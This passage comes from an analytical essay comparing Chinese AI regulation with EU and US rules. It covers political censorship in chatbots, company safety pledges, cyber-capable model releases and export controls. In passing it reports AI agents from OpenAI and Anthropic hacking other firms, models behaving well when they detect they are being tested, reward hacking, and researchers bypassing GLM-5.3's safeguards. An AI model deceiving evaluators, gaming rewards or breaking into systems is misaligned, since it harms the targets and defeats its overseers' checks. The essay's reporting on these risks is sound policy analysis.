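The team also asked GPT-3.5 political questions about China in both languages. Human raters, who saw the answers unlabelled and in a single language, judged the Chinese answer more favourable to the government 75% of the time. For questions about other subjects, the split was about even. OpenAI does not file its models with the CAC, so a favourable answer in Chinese is weak evidence that a Chinese company has deliberately slanted its model. Messing, a co-author, later found that newer models complete distinctive state-media phrases from memory at substantially higher rates.

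Pan and Xu therefore looked for patterns that training data could not easily explain. If the data were the main cause, refusals should depend mostly on whether the question was asked in Chinese. Models did refuse more in Chinese, but this difference was much smaller than the one between Chinese and American models. On 30 milder questions about Chinese politics, the Chinese models refused far less, so general caution or poor engineering is unlikely to explain their refusals. ChatGLM, the only Chinese model tested from before the 2023 rules, had the lowest refusal rate. This may reflect the absence of those rules, but ChatGLM also has academic origins, which may have made its developers less strict.

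Liu and colleagues tested whether Chinese models confuse criticism with organising by asking them to classify the requests without helping with them. Three of the four models correctly labelled criticism as non-organising 95% of the time, so they can evidently tell the two apart. The fourth, ByteDance's Doubao, refused to classify many of the requests about organising in China.

There is also more direct evidence of filtering. Ernie Bot sometimes told Pan and Xu to change the subject and then erased the conversation, and Alibaba's platform blocked some of Liu and colleagues' requests with an error code for failed data inspection. The CAC reported that, during its 2025 campaign against AI abuse, Baichuan had stopped using questionable data sources and the security company 360 had become better at blocking politically sensitive content. The CAC's report is better evidence of deliberate filtering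 than any comparison of refusal rates, because the regulator presented these changes as successes.

Baichuan's case also blurs the distinction between deliberate filtering and gaps in training data. When a company drops a source to satisfy the CAC, it is filtering deliberately, but this affects users through a gap in the training data.

The measurements show that Chinese models withhold more about Chinese politics than American ones do. Based on the CAC's report, some of this is almost certainly deliberate, but it is not known how much. To find out, researchers would need to train the same model with and without the political rules, which no company has offered to fund.

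### What survives abroad

A foreign company that downloads an open-weight model avoids the filters on the developer's website but keeps whatever the developer trained into the model. The effect depends partly on the language its customers use. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Moonshot's open-weight model Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025. Its answers agreed with about 26% of the Communist Party's talking points in Chinese and 7% in English, with very little agreement in Spanish or Arabic.

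An English-speaking customer might therefore notice no censorship, while a Chinese speaker in Vancouver would get an answer much closer to the one given in Beijing. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* warns of this harm to the diaspora and reports signs of censorship in every model tested.

In its earlier report, CAISI found that DeepSeek's models gave four times as many inaccurate and misleading answers to politically sensitive questions as American models did, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). The two reports' scores are not comparable because CAISI changed its questions. CAISI is also hardly neutral, since its parent agency, NIST, announced the DeepSeek report with a statement from the US commerce secretary about "American vs. adversary AI". However, its results are broadly consistent with those of the academic studies, which makes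 them more credible.

Companies can apparently remove much of the censorship. CTGT, a San Francisco company, used distillation, training a new model on the answers of DeepSeek V4 Flash. Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, reported that DeepSeek's model answered that there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, while the new model answered that the evidence showed the state had held them in "internment-type facilities". CTGT tested both models on 152 pairs of questions, each matching a question about China with a similar one that was not. But it tested only one pair of models and cannot explain why the censorship disappeared. CTGT built the new model for finance, so its training data may have included few political answers.

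American models have a milder version of the same problem. *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), by the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, tested ten models, two of them from DeepSeek. Working in English and from Australia, the board asked for protest flyers and satirical poems about governments. On average, the models refused 34% of requests about five countries, including China, that punish political criticism, and 14% of requests about five freer places.

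Osmonbekov (2026) gives some of the individual results in the business magazine Fortune. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick each refused all five requests for a flyer against Xi Jinping but wrote all five against Donald Trump. Google's Gemini 3 Flash and xAI's Grok 4 Fast refused none of the requests for flyers or poems, so developers can evidently avoid this difference in treatment. The board could not determine its cause. A model's refusal to criticise Xi is therefore not enough to show that Chinese regulation is responsible.

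### The human-rights criticism

Censorship is the most obvious complaint and the one with the best evidence. Many of Pan and Xu's questions came from Human Rights Watch's reports for 2015 to 2022, so a model's refusal to answer often withholds information about a documented abuse. The Oversight Board judges restrictions by Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which protects the right to seek and share information. The UN committee that interprets the covenant considers laws against criticising a government incompatible with it. China signed the covenant in 1998 but has never ratified it.

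Surveillance is a further concern, partly because of what the standard requires. Providers must scan what users type and suspend service to those who repeatedly enter prohibited content. If the model runs on a user's phone or laptop, it must keep safety logs that the provider can collect over the network or by export from the device. The standard also lets users stop a company from training on their conversations, in no more than four clicks, but this does not prevent the police from asking the company for its records.

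Critics also object that nobody independent can check the regulator. Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political freedom, classes China as "not free". Chinese courts work under the party's leadership, and no Chinese newspaper could easily publish the results above. By contrast, a German newspaper that thought a regulator had gone too far could print the banned words and sue the regulator. Chinese users cannot see the keyword lists, because companies write them and regulators do not publish them.

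The Chinese government replies that every state restricts some speech to protect social order, and that a country may decide which values its technology carries. China's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 applies this argument to other countries. It calls on AI suppliers to obey local laws and opposes using AI to disrupt another country's social order. Waight and colleagues' results give some support to the argument about values. If state media can influence a model's answers, a model trained mostly on American text probably has American assumptions, and a government could reasonably want an alternative.

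The argument about social order is weaker. The covenant also lets governments restrict speech to protect public order and national security, but only by law and only as far as necessary. Liu and colleagues' requests were all lawful and peaceful, yet the Chinese models refused most of those about China, including many that supported the government. The violence of some patriotic crowds in the past, as in the anti-Japanese protests of 2012, might justify caution about rallies, but it doesn't justify refusing to help someone write a complaint.

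Some scholars reply that Western critics notice the political rules and overlook the rest. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared 44 government and company documents from the two countries and found at least moderate agreement on every major category of risk except privacy, where agreement was weak. The standard partly supports this reply, since it requires consent before a company trains on personal data and requires services for minors to let guardians limit the minors' use. It does not list fraud, but the consent requirement in the deepfake rules helps address it.

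However, the standard does not give these risks equal weight. Companies must compile keywords and refusal questions for the core-values and discrimination risks, but not for privacy or commercial wrongdoing. Only three of the 31 risks are mainly about protecting the state: subversion, harm to national security or image, and separatism. Regulators could remove those three without changing the rules on privacy and children, so these protections do not depend on the censorship.

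## Whether Chinese AI developers act on the safety language

Chinese regulators test a chatbot's political answers before launch, but most of what they have written about AI that hacks computers or escapes human control is advisory. Companies therefore decide for themselves how much to do about these dangers, and their conduct is a reasonable test of whether the official safety language affects what developers do.

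### Concordia's measurements

Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, tests models from 15 leading developers worldwide, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. Its monitoring platform covers cyber attacks, biological and chemical risks, and loss of control. According to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, it was the first platform in China to focus on catastrophic risks. Each model gets a risk index that combines its dangerous abilities with the strength of its safeguards, so a model that gets better at writing malware but no better at refusing to write it is rated as riskier.

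Concordia's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, reported in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse had improved in the first quarter, while safety against loss of control had stagnated. Misuse is the easier problem to work on. A developer can write a thousand requests for help with nerve agents, train the model to refuse them and count the refusals. Developers have no equally simple method for dealing with a model that behaves well because it has detected that it is being tested.

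On 12 August Concordia reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. This is compatible with the May finding if abilities grew faster than safeguards. Some of the jump could also come from changes in the tests, because Concordia had launched a second version of its platform on 19 July. But abilities did grow quickly in 2026, at least in hacking. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that in April two closed American models made some of the largest jumps it had seen since testing began.

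These results reveal little about China in particular, because the platform covers developers everywhere. Concordia AI has a stake in the field it measures, though its findings have not been favorable to the industry. CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, also found that most of the coding models it evaluated lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse for cyber attacks, according to Concordia.

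### The safety association and the company pledges

China's nearest equivalent to the British institute is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which debuted alongside the Paris AI summit in February 2025. It is a coalition of existing institutions, including Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT. Its leaders include Xue Lan, who chaired the committee behind the 2019 ethics principles; Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister; and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award in computer science. An official of the National Development and Reform Commission has publicly confirmed that the government backs it.

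In October 2025, however, the association had no dedicated staff, no budget of its own and no Chinese-language website, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*. The lack of a Chinese-language website is strange for a body that wants to influence Chinese developers. A 2024 party decision had called for an "AI safety supervision system", and many observers expected a body that would test advanced models in China. Instead, the association has mostly talked to foreigners. Its founding document calls for "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that could be catastrophic, but the association was not set up to do the testing that such thresholds need. Tsinghua University's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026) describes a closed-door discussion of evaluation and standards that the association organised at the World AI Conference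 in Shanghai in July 2026.

Some of its members have done more on their own. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia published a detailed framework for managing the risks of frontier models, then used it to evaluate Chinese and foreign models. They used software from the British institute for some of the tests. AI Frontiers considers this a significant step, though from a low base.

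In December 2024, 17 Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, made their own safety commitments, which an industry alliance under CAICT published. The text closely follows the pledge that developers from several countries made at the Seoul AI summit that May. Under the Seoul pledge, each company is meant to state what level of severe risk it would not accept and how it would stay below that level. The alliance presented the Chinese commitments again in July 2025, with slightly more about frontier risks and international cooperation. DeepSeek, by then the most famous of the original signatories, was missing from the second round.

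According to AI Frontiers, none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul pledge had fulfilled it by October 2025, and compliance was patchy worldwide. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert assessment led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found that at least 12 companies had published frontier safety frameworks by November, but publishing a framework does not guarantee that it is adequate. In the December edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2025), the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, criticised Meta for setting its trigger for action too high. It also found that Elon Musk's xAI had not explained what it would do if a model crossed one of its thresholds. Z.ai, as Zhipu is known outside China, had begun to disclose more about how it assesses risk, as had xAI.

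For the next edition, *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, seven outside reviewers graded nine companies. Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and the French company Mistral did not answer the institute's questionnaire. The title of Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) summarizes the general trend. Protection against AI escaping human control was the weakest category across the industry. The institute has long campaigned for strong action on such risks, so its reviewers were unlikely to be lenient, but they had the same complaint about American and Chinese companies. Broken pledges are therefore weak evidence that Chinese companies are less sincere than others.

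### The two-week delay of GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced its model GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but said it would withhold the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. During that time only selected security partners could use the model, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A Concordia researcher quoted in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory publicly citing safety as the reason for delaying an open release.

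In its model card, *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai wrote that cyber capability "developed faster than we expected". The model scored 54.4 on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Its predecessor had scored 24.4, and the best American model 78.0. Z.ai's surprise is a little odd, since Axios reports that the company had deliberately trained the model on hacking tasks. Warning that a product is almost too powerful to release also helps to market it.

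Z.ai added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and trained the model to reject malicious tasks. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past these safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against safeguarded Claude models. The researchers work for Anthropic, which makes Claude and competes with Z.ai, so they have a reason to stress the difference. Z.ai could have published its own figures in response, but its model card has long notes on benchmark settings and no results from the fortnight of safety testing.

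The delay was also short compared with the time defenders already had. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, placed GLM-5.3 about four months behind the American frontier in cyber capability, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). That gap gave defenders with access to the best closed models roughly four months to find and fix flaws, and Z.ai gave its chosen partners two more weeks. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* points out that Anthropic and OpenAI impose a lasting restriction by requiring organisations to register before using the models most capable of cyberattacks. Z.ai couldn't do the same once it published the weights under a licence that lets anyone modify them.

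### What Moonshot removed

For Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it introduced on 24 October, Moonshot instead removed cyber-related material from the training data and from the simulated environments in which the model practises, while keeping general coding skills. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026) reports that the model scored 81.0% on the company's internal cyber benchmark, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures.

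This is better evidence of sincerity than a two-week wait, because Moonshot gave up some performance that it could have sold. The timing is slight further evidence. The government had proposed export controls on AI hacking tools only eight days earlier, and a company would struggle to filter its data and retrain a model of that size in that time, so Moonshot probably made its decision before the proposal, though it may have anticipated the controls.

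The loss was modest, however, and K3.1 Pro still outperformed its predecessor with the measures in place. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, had found that the earlier Kimi K3 was already better at cyber attacks than any open-weight model available in June. Moonshot says it aims to avoid releasing weights that "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", which leaves it free to match the frontier. Moonshot is still some months behind the best American models, so this promise is not yet demanding.

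ByteDance has a new safety department, which Concordia's newsletter covered on 15 October. A department costs a company of that size very little, but it will matter if it can postpone a launch that the product team wants. The same issue described DeepSeek's efforts against reward hacking, in which an AI agent raises its training score without doing the task properly. DeepSeek evidently works on at least one problem that alignment researchers care about, although it did not join the 2025 commitments. It also has a commercial reason to do so, since customers don't want to pay for an agent that only appears to finish its tasks.

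### Why the state likes open weights

The official position is hardest to reconcile with open-weight release, which the government promotes even though its own AI Safety Governance Framework warns that users can remove a model's safeguards and that developers cannot patch every copy.

One attraction of releasing open-weight models is influence. Graham Webster, in Tech Policy Press' *Will China crack down on open weight models*, notes that the releases by DeepSeek and Alibaba put Chinese technology into workflows around the world while American companies kept even their older models closed. People who build on a free Chinese model may think more kindly of China. Webster infers from the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 that officials did not consider the risk unacceptable, but they may not have examined it closely.

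Chinese companies also release their models openly because they are short of chips. American export controls limit how many advanced chips they can buy, so a popular model may have more users than its developer can serve. If the weights are public, other companies can run the model on their own machines. Scientific American explains that Moonshot can let them host Kimi K3 and still sell its own access to it. Because open release is partly a way around the shortage, companies might share their models less freely if they had all the chips they wanted.

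Developers also defend open models on safety grounds, arguing that security teams can inspect them, modify them and use them for defence, as The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports. For example, when OpenAI's models broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in 2026, the platform used GLM-5.2 to investigate because the guardrails on American frontier models had made them decline to help. However, attackers can get the same model, without most of the usual safeguards.

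| Safeguard | Who used it | Once anyone can download the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Screening of risky requests | Z.ai | Works only where the host chooses to run it |
| Monitoring of the model's work | Z.ai | Works only where the host chooses to run it |
| Training the model to refuse | Z.ai | Comes with the weights, but users can train it away |
| Leaving hacking data out of training | Moonshot | Comes with the weights; an attacker has to supply the missing data and training |
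| Delay and early access for defenders | Z.ai | Ends on the day of release |

Moonshot's method looks the most durable, since it is harder to train a model in a new skill than to remove its refusals. But the method is limited, because a model that is good at programming already has much of the knowledge a hacker needs. It also does not address loss of control, which could begin with a developer's own model before release.

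### The October export-control draft

By July 2026 the government was itself considering limits on foreign access to Chinese developers' best models. The commerce ministry discussed the limits with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, according to a Reuters report cited by CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank. The most drastic option was a ban on releasing such models publicly.

On 16 October the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to China's list of banned or restricted exports. Of these, 23 concern AI, including large language models, agents and computing clusters. Another 12 concern solar power and five concern biomedicine, according to Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026), which draws on the ministries' announcement. Companies would be barred from exporting 14 of the 40 and would need a licence to export the other 26. The ministries took comments until 15 November.

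| Activity | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| Exporting AI technology that generates or alters malicious code | Prohibited |
| Exporting AI technology that finds software vulnerabilities | Restricted |
| Sending a restricted model abroad to run on local servers | Covered |
| Serving foreign users through a website, an app or a programming interface | Exempt |
| Technology already public through open-source release or academic papers | Exempt |

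The distinction between access and export makes sense as a safety measure, because a company can watch what its online customers do and ban an attacker, but it can't recall a file it has exported. It makes equal sense as industrial policy, because the technology stays in China while foreigners pay to use it. The commerce ministry gives a security reason for the cyber entries, saying that people could use such tools against critical infrastructure. But the same list includes solar panels, so safety was not the only purpose, and the ministry calls the review routine.

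GLM-5.3 seems to fall outside the draft because its weights were public by the end of August, but its successor may be covered, since the exemption applies only to what is already public. Until the final list takes effect, the ministries also require companies to register specified exports in advance. On 22 October, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to release models openly and license them overseas, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). If registration began with the ministries' announcement, it took at most six days, which would leave little time to test a model.

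Catherine Thorbecke's Straits Times column *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) concludes that Beijing is not cutting off the supply of open models but is making clear that it can. Concordia's newsletter similarly said that the controls were not the end of open weights. The draft would give officials a legal way to stop a dangerous release, but nobody outside the ministries yet knows how dangerous a model would have to be to qualify.

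### Diplomacy or a real change?

Sceptics think Chinese safety language is mainly for foreign audiences. It lets China present itself as the responsible power and gives its diplomats something to discuss with Western governments that worry about AI. The safety association fits this account well, since it had a spokesperson before it had staff. AI Frontiers concludes that China's policies at home and abroad put development and growth ahead of frontier safety. When several American AI leaders called for slower development in September 2026, the Chinese foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering" (Lee, 2026, *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*). Donald Trump also rejected it, so a refusal to slow down does not distinguish China from the United States.

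The filing system is stronger evidence for the sceptics. When regulators care about a risk, they know how to make companies act on it. Their tests for political content, for example, can keep a company from launching a chatbot that is too frank about politics. But the 31 risks in the filing standard do not include loss of control, and the standard has no test for whether a model would resist being switched off.

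The opposing view is that Chinese developers now take the risks seriously because their own models pose them. Laboratories had no reason to worry about releasing models that could not write a working exploit, but GLM-5.3 can write one, and Z.ai changed its release plan. Some of the warnings also come from scientists who are respected within China. Yao, China's most decorated computer scientist, said in 2025 that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people", according to MIRI. There is little diplomatic advantage for China in his saying so.

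Both accounts are probably right about different things. The 2026 cases are hard to explain as diplomacy, because companies bore the cost and no published rule required it. But they all concern hacking, which could bring a developer angry customers, foreign bans and new export rules within months. Chinese officials and scientists have said a good deal about loss of control, but companies have shown much less. Concordia's May finding fits this pattern, although it also covers Western developers.

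A mandatory test for dangerous capabilities in the filing process, which companies could fail, would count heavily against the sceptics, especially if regulators then held back a popular model. So would a safety association with its own testers and the right to examine models before release. The sceptics' case would be stronger if officials used the export list to keep AI hacking tools from foreigners while helping Chinese companies publish the same tools at home, where anyone could copy them. More speeches, frameworks and departments will not settle the matter, because both sides expect them.

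Companies can supply evidence without waiting for the government. Z.ai could publish what its testers found in those two weeks and what result would have led it to withhold the weights. Moonshot's promise will be more informative once one of its models reaches the frontier, because keeping the promise would then mean holding back a model that could have taken the lead.

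## How Chinese regulation differs from that of the European Union and the United States

In *Digital Empires* (2023), the best-known comparison of the three systems, Columbia law professor Anu Bradford calls the American approach to technology market-driven, the Chinese approach state-driven and the European approach rights-driven. American policymakers distrust government interference and leave most decisions to companies. China's government uses technology to strengthen the economy and its own control. European governments regulate companies to protect individual rights and democracy. These are differences in emphasis, since every government cares about all of these goals to some extent.

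Bradford's labels are still in use. The University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths*, for instance, contrasts a rights-centric EU with a market-driven United States and attributes the difference partly to values. But Bradford wrote before the EU adopted its AI Act and before the White House began asking developers for early access to their models, so the labels are worth checking against the newer rules.

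### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act is a single law covering AI in every industry, while China's legislature keeps putting off a law of this kind. The act entered into force in August 2024 and sorts uses of AI by risk. It bans a few practices, such as using AI to manipulate people in harmful ways. It allows high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants or decides on loans, if the provider manages the risks, documents the system and lets people oversee it. The maker of a chatbot mainly has to tell users that they are talking to AI, and the maker of a spam filter has almost no duties.

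The EU's AI Act has a separate chapter on general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and DeepSeek. Providers must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Developers of open-source models can skip most of the documentation unless the model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Providers of models with systemic risk must also test them and reduce risks of large-scale harm, including biological weapons, cyber attacks and loss of control. In China, loss of control appears mainly in advisory documents.

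Fines can reach 7% of worldwide annual turnover for banned practices and 3% for most other breaches, according to EUbusiness.

The Act also binds governments. A welfare office that wants to use high-risk software to decide who gets benefits will first have to assess the effect on people's fundamental rights and send the result to the regulator. The Commission is consulting on a form for this assessment, as Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports. (Military and national-security uses are exempt, so the Act does not reach every part of the state.)

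Welfare offices have until December 2027 because of the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before many of the high-risk rules were due to apply. In the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), lawmakers explained that technical standards and national authorities were running late, which would have made compliance much more expensive. The law firm Cooley compares the old and new dates:

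| Rules | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on the most harmful practices | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties on general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| The Commission's powers to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Chatbot disclosure and deepfake labels | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Hidden marks in the output of AI generators already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
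| Ban on AI that makes child abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent | None (new) | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring, education and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products, such as toys and medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The European Commission had proposed to stop requiring providers to register systems that they themselves judged not to be high-risk. Lawmakers kept the requirement in the final law and only simplified the form.

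The AI Office, a department of the Commission, supervises general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, access models for testing, order corrections and impose fines, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It can also restrict a model's access to the European market (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). National authorities check most other systems once they are on the market, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026).

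Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Its first real test followed when AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic hacked other firms. Constantin (2026) writes in *AI must remain under human direction* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such incidents. By late November, the Commission was asking both companies how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since.

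It is doubtful how well the office can check the answers. In an open letter reported by Uuk, campaigners and researchers complained that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. One of the groups behind the letter, Pour Demain, had recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

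### Washington's federal measures

The United States has no general AI law. The Trump administration set out its approach in America's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which recommends more than 90 federal actions to speed up innovation, build data centres and sell American AI abroad. The plan tells agencies to remove rules that hold AI back and to consider a state's AI laws when awarding some federal money. It also encourages open-weight models. It assigns CAISI, the government's testing centre, to look for security risks in leading models and for Communist Party talking points in Chinese ones.

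The Trump administration became more cautious in April 2026, when Anthropic limited the release of its Mythos model because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. On 2 June, Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI, after withdrawing an earlier version over concerns about American competitiveness. The order requires officials to design a framework through which developers can voluntarily give the government access to certain frontier models for 30 days before deployment, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. It also aims to strengthen the cybersecurity of federal systems and critical infrastructure, and directs the attorney general to prioritise certain existing laws (Latham & Watkins, 2026).

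NPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) quotes a clause saying the framework should not be read as a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". CAISI already had voluntary agreements with major developers to test models for cyber, biological and chemical risks before release, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Developers have reasons to cooperate, since the government is a large customer and can cause them trouble in other ways. Chinese companies would be familiar with voluntary cooperation under this kind of pressure, though American companies can refuse more openly.

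Congress would have to pass a law to make the checks compulsory. Stan (2026) reported in September, in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, that Senate negotiators want a duty of care for AI companies and a government power to block unsafe models. In June, House members Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a milder draft that would write existing federal programmes into law, according to Kelley (2026), in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*. Roll Call reported in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) that a safety group thought their draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Both the Senate and House drafts would override state AI laws, the House one for three years.

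In December 2025, without waiting for Congress, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. A federal proposal in July 2026 targeted state laws that the administration considers ideological. It mentioned Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination", but Sequeira (2026) pointed out in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that Colorado had already repealed the ban.

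### California, New York and Illinois

Three US states have written rules for the most powerful models. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers.

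Large developers must also send California regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use only internally. China's filing system covers only public services and has no equivalent requirement.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It imposes similar duties and sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. These audits would partly address the European letter's complaint about relying on companies' own declarations.

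### One chatbot in three places

Suppose a company with $2 billion in annual revenue launches a new general-purpose chatbot in December 2026 and publishes the model's weights. Training took 2 × 10²⁶ operations, more than both the European and the Californian thresholds.

| | China | EU | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must know before launch | The CAC, which has to approve the filing | The Commission, within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold | No agency; the company publishes a report by the day of launch |
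| Which harms count | 31 listed risks, political ones first | Large-scale harm, including weapons, cyber attacks, loss of control and threats to fundamental rights | Catastrophes involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
| What the company publishes | Its filing details | A summary of the training content | A safety framework, a report on the model and a summary of the training data |
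| Who checks | CAC offices, before and after launch | The AI Office, which can demand access to the model | The attorney general, if something seems wrong |
| Penalty | Warning, correction or suspension; larger fines under other laws | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher; withdrawal of the model | Up to $1 million per violation of SB 53 |
| How the company can object | Administrative review or court, in principle | The EU's courts, which can cancel, reduce or increase a fine | In court, where the state has to sue to collect a penalty |

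Of China, the European Union and the United States, only China requires a company to wait for an official's agreement before launching a model. In the European Union, the company has to inform the European Commission about the model, possibly months before launch, but it doesn't need a reply.

The open weights make little difference to these duties, because the EU's open-source exemption does not cover models with systemic risk and SB 53 has no exemption for open weights. Open weights matter more for the penalties, because the AI Office can order the company to withdraw a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

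The rules differ more for a much smaller company. If it trained its open model with a hundredth of the computing power, SB 53 would no longer apply, and in Europe it would mainly need a copyright policy, a training summary and a notice to users that the chatbot is AI. In China it would still need a full filing. American and European lawmakers used computing power as a threshold because they worry about what a very capable model could do, while Chinese regulators give small developers little relief because they worry more about the content any model might produce for the public.

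Authorities in both the European Union and the United States are responding to the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The European Commission has so far sent questions. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). Either case could take years if OpenAI fights it.

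### What document studies can measure

Some researchers have compared the systems by tagging each passage in policy documents by subject and counting the results. Du (2025), in *Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI*, a doctoral thesis at the Lyceum of the Philippines University, did this for texts from 2017 to 2024 and arrived at much the same three models as Bradford. In the Chinese documents, binding legislation made up 37.9% of the mentions of regulatory approaches, which Du interprets as an overwhelming emphasis. But China has no general AI law and the EU does, so a count of mentions is a poor guide to what binding law each has.

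Siddiqui and colleagues, who worked more closely with the texts, found broad agreement between American and Chinese documents on the main risks. They collected the documents in April 2024, read them in the original languages and tagged passages by type of risk and type of governance. Two of them then graded each overlap as strong, moderate or weak, and settled disagreements by discussion. They did not calculate how consistently the coders tagged passages.

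The study's sample is a larger problem than the coding. It has about twice as many Chinese documents as American ones, and it excludes state and city policies, including California's. Much of the American material came from Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump revoked in January 2025.

Another limit is that similarly worded documents can differ greatly in how binding they are. Siddiqui and colleagues found strong overlap on transparency for users, citing a Chinese safety standard and a risk framework from NIST, the American standards agency. A Chinese company that ignores the standard may not be able to launch its chatbot, whereas the American framework is voluntary.

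Agreement between written rules can also disappear quickly. An earlier comparison by Giardini and Fritz (2024), which Siddiqui and colleagues review, found meaningful alignment on algorithmic discrimination. By July 2026, the Trump administration was attacking Colorado's law on the subject while Chinese companies still had to test their chatbots for nine kinds of discrimination, the opposite of what Bradford's labels alone would probably lead a reader to expect.

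### Where the labels fit

The purpose of regulation best supports Bradford's division. The laws of the EU and China differ more clearly than their stated aims of "human-centric" AI and a "people-centred" approach, which Agenda Pública considers compatible. When the EU banned AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent, lawmakers explained in the preamble why the ban was a justified interference with freedom of expression and the freedom to conduct a business. They limited it to realistic images of identifiable people. A company that did not design its system for this purpose only has to take reasonable and adequate precautions. China's ban on generating content that harms the nation's image has no comparable limits.

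Bradford's division also fits the courts, but it fits the regulators less well. The AI Office is not very independent because it belongs to the Commission, which also promotes the European AI industry. Nor is the US attorney general, whom the president can dismiss at will. Companies and states can, however, take their disputes to independent judges.

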